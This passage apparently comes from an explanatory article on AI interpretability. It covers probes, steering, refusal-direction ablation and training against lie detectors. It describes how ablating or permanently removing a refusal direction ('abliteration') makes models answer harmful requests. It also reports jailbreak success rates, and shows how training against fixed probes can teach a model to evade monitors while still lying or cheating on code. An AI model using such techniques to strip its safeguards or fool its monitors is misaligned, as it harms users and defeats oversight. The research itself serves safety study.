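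The verbalizer's main weakness is that it confabulates, or makes things up. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An investigator can treat each description as a hypothesis and test it another way, but there is no time to do this when the description feeds an automatic alarm.

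The computation required is another obstacle. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, so if each description is 100 tokens long, describing every token of a conversation would take roughly 100 times as much computation as processing the conversation. A monitor would have to select a few tokens, and something would still have to read the descriptions and decide which are alarming. Even so, Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

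## From reading a concept to changing behaviour

A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs and see how this affects its answers. This tests whether the model uses the information a probe reads, and the same methods might make a model more honest or less harmful.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to an activation h:

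h′ = h + αw

The number α, which the benchmark *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) calls the steering multiplier, sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Ablation instead subtracts the activation's projection onto the direction:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 3). For ablation, w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), whose projection onto w is 1 − 1 = 0. Every activation has a projection of zero after ablation, so a probe along w would give all texts the same score.

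Steering along a direction w tests whether later layers respond to it, while ablating w tests whether a behaviour depends on it. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text. Ablation removes only the component that an activation h already has along w, so h is unchanged when w·h = 0.

### Why a readable direction may do nothing

Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, both +1 when the model is about to deceive and −1 when it is not, but its output depends only on the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate and is always right. Steering along (1, 0) changes the probe's score but not the model's output. Ablating (1, 0) sets the score to zero, but the model deceives as often as before, so an operator who watched only the probe would wrongly conclude that the deception had stopped.

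The training method can determine which copy of a concept a probe relies on. Suppose the variance within each class is 0.01 for the first copy and 1 for the second. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2), and adding it moves both copies equally. Linear discriminant analysis divides each coordinate of that difference by its variance, which gives (200, 2). Adding enough of this direction to move the first copy by 2 moves the second by only 0.02. This direction classifies better because it relies on the less noisy copy, but it is nearly useless for steering if the model's behaviour depends on the second.

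Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, saw this pattern in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when they compared several ways of finding a direction that represents how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best across classification, steering and ablation (removing the direction). A direction based on the difference between two prompts classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

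### Honesty and refusal

In the same paper, Zou and colleagues gave an early and influential demonstration of honesty steering. They presented a model with true statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and took the main direction along which the paired activations differed. This direction distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of new examples. Adding it made a model told to lie correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain, while subtracting it made an honest model place the highest mountain in the United States.

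The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For this test, the researchers took directions from instructions to give truthful or untruthful answers. The table shows the share of questions that two Llama 2 models got right:

| Intervention | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Adding a fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
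| Adding a direction computed anew for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The method computes a new direction for each question by running the question under both instructions and taking the difference, so most of the improvement did not come from a fixed direction of the kind a linear probe uses. The extra runs more than triple the computation. TruthfulQA also scores correctness, so a higher score doesn't show that the model more often says what it believes.

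Refusal gave a much stronger result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They proceeded as follows:

1. For every layer, and for each token of the formatting between the user's message and the reply, they computed the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.
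2. They tried all these directions on separate instructions and kept the one that worked best, meaning that ablating it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and the model otherwise changed little.
3. They tested that direction on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless instructions.

Ablating the direction at every layer, so that no later layer could write it back, made the models comply with many harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had previously refused. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

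The researchers could also make the change permanent. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

so that the model could no longer write anything along r. This is how people make the "abliterated" models described earlier, and it cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. On a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from 7% to 79%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 23% with its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, and 80% without it.

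Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on behaviour, whereas researchers usually select a probe for its accuracy. Their result is therefore good evidence about what controls refusal but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. They acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and later work that separated harmfulness from refusal examined this question.

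The claim that refusal has a single direction also needs qualification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of unclear ones. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation left other components of refusal in place. One direction can therefore be enough to change a behaviour even when others are involved.

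An experiment by Arditi and colleagues also supports the earlier point that a refusal probe could miss the attacks that work. When they added a particular string of characters to harmful requests, a small Qwen model stopped refusing them, and the projection onto the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. They tested only one string on one model.

### Fifty-five directions for harm

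If many kinds of harm shared one direction, a developer might be able to suppress them all at once. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 55 harm probes mentioned earlier, which cover categories such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using ten harmful prompts per category and safe prompts from Alpaca, a general collection.

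To see how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors fill, they used singular value decomposition. It finds perpendicular directions and gives each one a value σ for how much of the vectors lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest number m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 probes had learned nearly the same direction.

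That direction may reflect the style of the prompts rather than harm in general. Every probe contrasted harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts, so any difference in style between the two collections would appear in all 55. The highest-scoring words support this suspicion, since the top ten for the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another shared nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The probes averaged 90% accuracy on new prompts from the same collections but only 65% on other datasets.

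Shah and colleagues then tried to make the model safer with these directions. They intervened either on the output of the attention part of a layer or on the residual stream, and had the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judge the replies to 100 harmful requests:

| Intervention | Safe replies, attention output | Safe replies, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% |
| Removing the main direction | 91% | 92% |
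| Removing all 55 directions | 91% | 94% |
| Steering away from the main direction, best strength | 100% | About 92% |

The paper's claim that steering nearly eliminates harmful replies is based on the attention-output column. In the residual stream, where most of the probes in the other studies operate, steering gave no consistent improvement, and according to the appendix, the result "varies wildly" with steering strength. Removing all the directions did better there, but it only raised the number of safe replies from the unmodified model's 89 out of 100 to 94. The high baseline left little room for improvement, and the best steering strength was chosen using the same 100 requests.

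A harder test used AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the model complies. Steering cut its success rate on Llama from 94% to 50%. The attack succeeded every time on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, with or without steering.

Removing a direction also left most of the information that distinguished the harmful prompts in the activations. When the researchers ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. The activations evidently held other copies of this information, which could explain why ablation changed so little.

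### A scholar living in 1500

Truth probes are a clearer case of a direction that tracks the model's answers without causing them. In the persona experiment mentioned earlier, which Ghosh posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, models answering as a scholar from 1500 called 41–89% of the period's false beliefs true, and the truth probes' scores shifted with their answers.

Changes in what the model represents as true appear to explain little of the persona's effect on its answers. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect shrank by only 0–13%. If a persona raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

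The simplest explanation is that the persona affects the probe's reading and the answer separately, so the reading predicts the answer without causing it. However, the answer could still depend on a representation of truth that the ablation missed, such as another copy or a nonlinear one. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism.

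This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's experiment, in which adding a truth direction moved a model's verdicts most of the way from false to true. A model can respond to a direction when someone adds it and still rely on other information when it plays a character.

Researchers also disagree about how much adopting a persona changes a model's truth-probe scores. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training Llama 3.3 70B to play a persona raised the probe scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by such claims 14% of the time.

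They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Probe readings for false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the claims in the test. Like Ghosh, they found that probes on models in character rated falsehoods the character would believe above other falsehoods on the same topics. The two studies disagree on how much the readings move, and they used different personas and statements.

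### Side effects of steering

An intervention that works may also have side effects. After Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so this drop may be part of the intended effect. Ablation seemed to harm the models' ability to predict ordinary text less than adding a direction did, as one would expect if ablation barely changes most activations.

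In Shah and colleagues' experiments, removing all 55 harm directions from the attention output lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 55% to 51%, while removing only the main one raised it to 60%. It's hard to see why removing a harm direction would improve general knowledge, so these figures may mostly reflect noise. Shah and colleagues also found that linear probes could tell steered activations from normal ones, and that this got easier with stronger steering. Strong steering therefore produces activations unlike those in a probe's training data, so an operator who steers a model should check that its monitors still work.

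Steering may also change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models while the models filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of finding a direction and found that the directions that controlled the answers were largely separate from those that controlled the behaviour. A developer who steers a model until it describes itself as cautious therefore cannot assume that it will act cautiously.

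### Probe scores as a training signal

Steering has to continue for as long as the model runs. A developer could instead make the change permanent by training the model to score better on a probe, but the model may learn to score well while still lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on how the training is done.

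The example with two copies of a concept shows how evasion can arise. If the probe reads only the first copy, training can lower the probe's score by changing that copy without changing the output, which depends on the second. If the developer then retrains the probe, it has to read the second copy, because the first no longer predicts deception. Further training then pushes the model to change the copy that affects its output.

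*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept updating as the model changed. For each token the model writes, the loss is

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful or dishonest. A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the loss, and a token with z = −1 or lower adds nothing. A second term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations.

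With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probes greatly reduced harmful answers. It also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with 16 per layer. General abilities hardly changed. In a comparison on harmful requests, this kind of training gave a better balance of safety and ability than steering.

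The harmlessness training had odd side effects, because a probe's score indicates what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by saying that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were broken text. The honesty training did not cause this problem, and the model it produced challenged false premises in the prompts.

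Because the models trained with updated probes avoided harm without refusing, their safety did not depend on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Removing that direction changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the standard Llama 3 8B model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The attacks in the study were not designed to defeat training with updated probes, so a determined attacker might do better.

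Some AI safety writers argue that developers should never train on the signals they use for monitoring, because this could destroy the monitor. The Zurich and Tübingen group tested this by training new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 on the original model, and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89. These results are encouraging, but the probes were tested on new examples of the same kind as their training data, so the results don't directly show that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

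Whether a probe stays reliable also depends on how its score is used in training. In the experiments above, the training algorithm computed which changes to the activations would lower the score, so it could directly find a way around a fixed probe. A developer can instead use the score only as a reward for a finished reply. The model then has to happen to produce an evasive reply before training can reinforce it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a probe trained beforehand stays largely reliable when developers use its score this way.

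Even training that uses no probe can make an existing probe less accurate, as with the harm direction for Gemma 3. In Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. Retraining the probe can correct for this if the new examples are similar enough to what the model learned. *Honesty Is a Race* describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Probes retrained on coding examples could still separate cheating from honest code, but retrained probes for deception in general did much worse.
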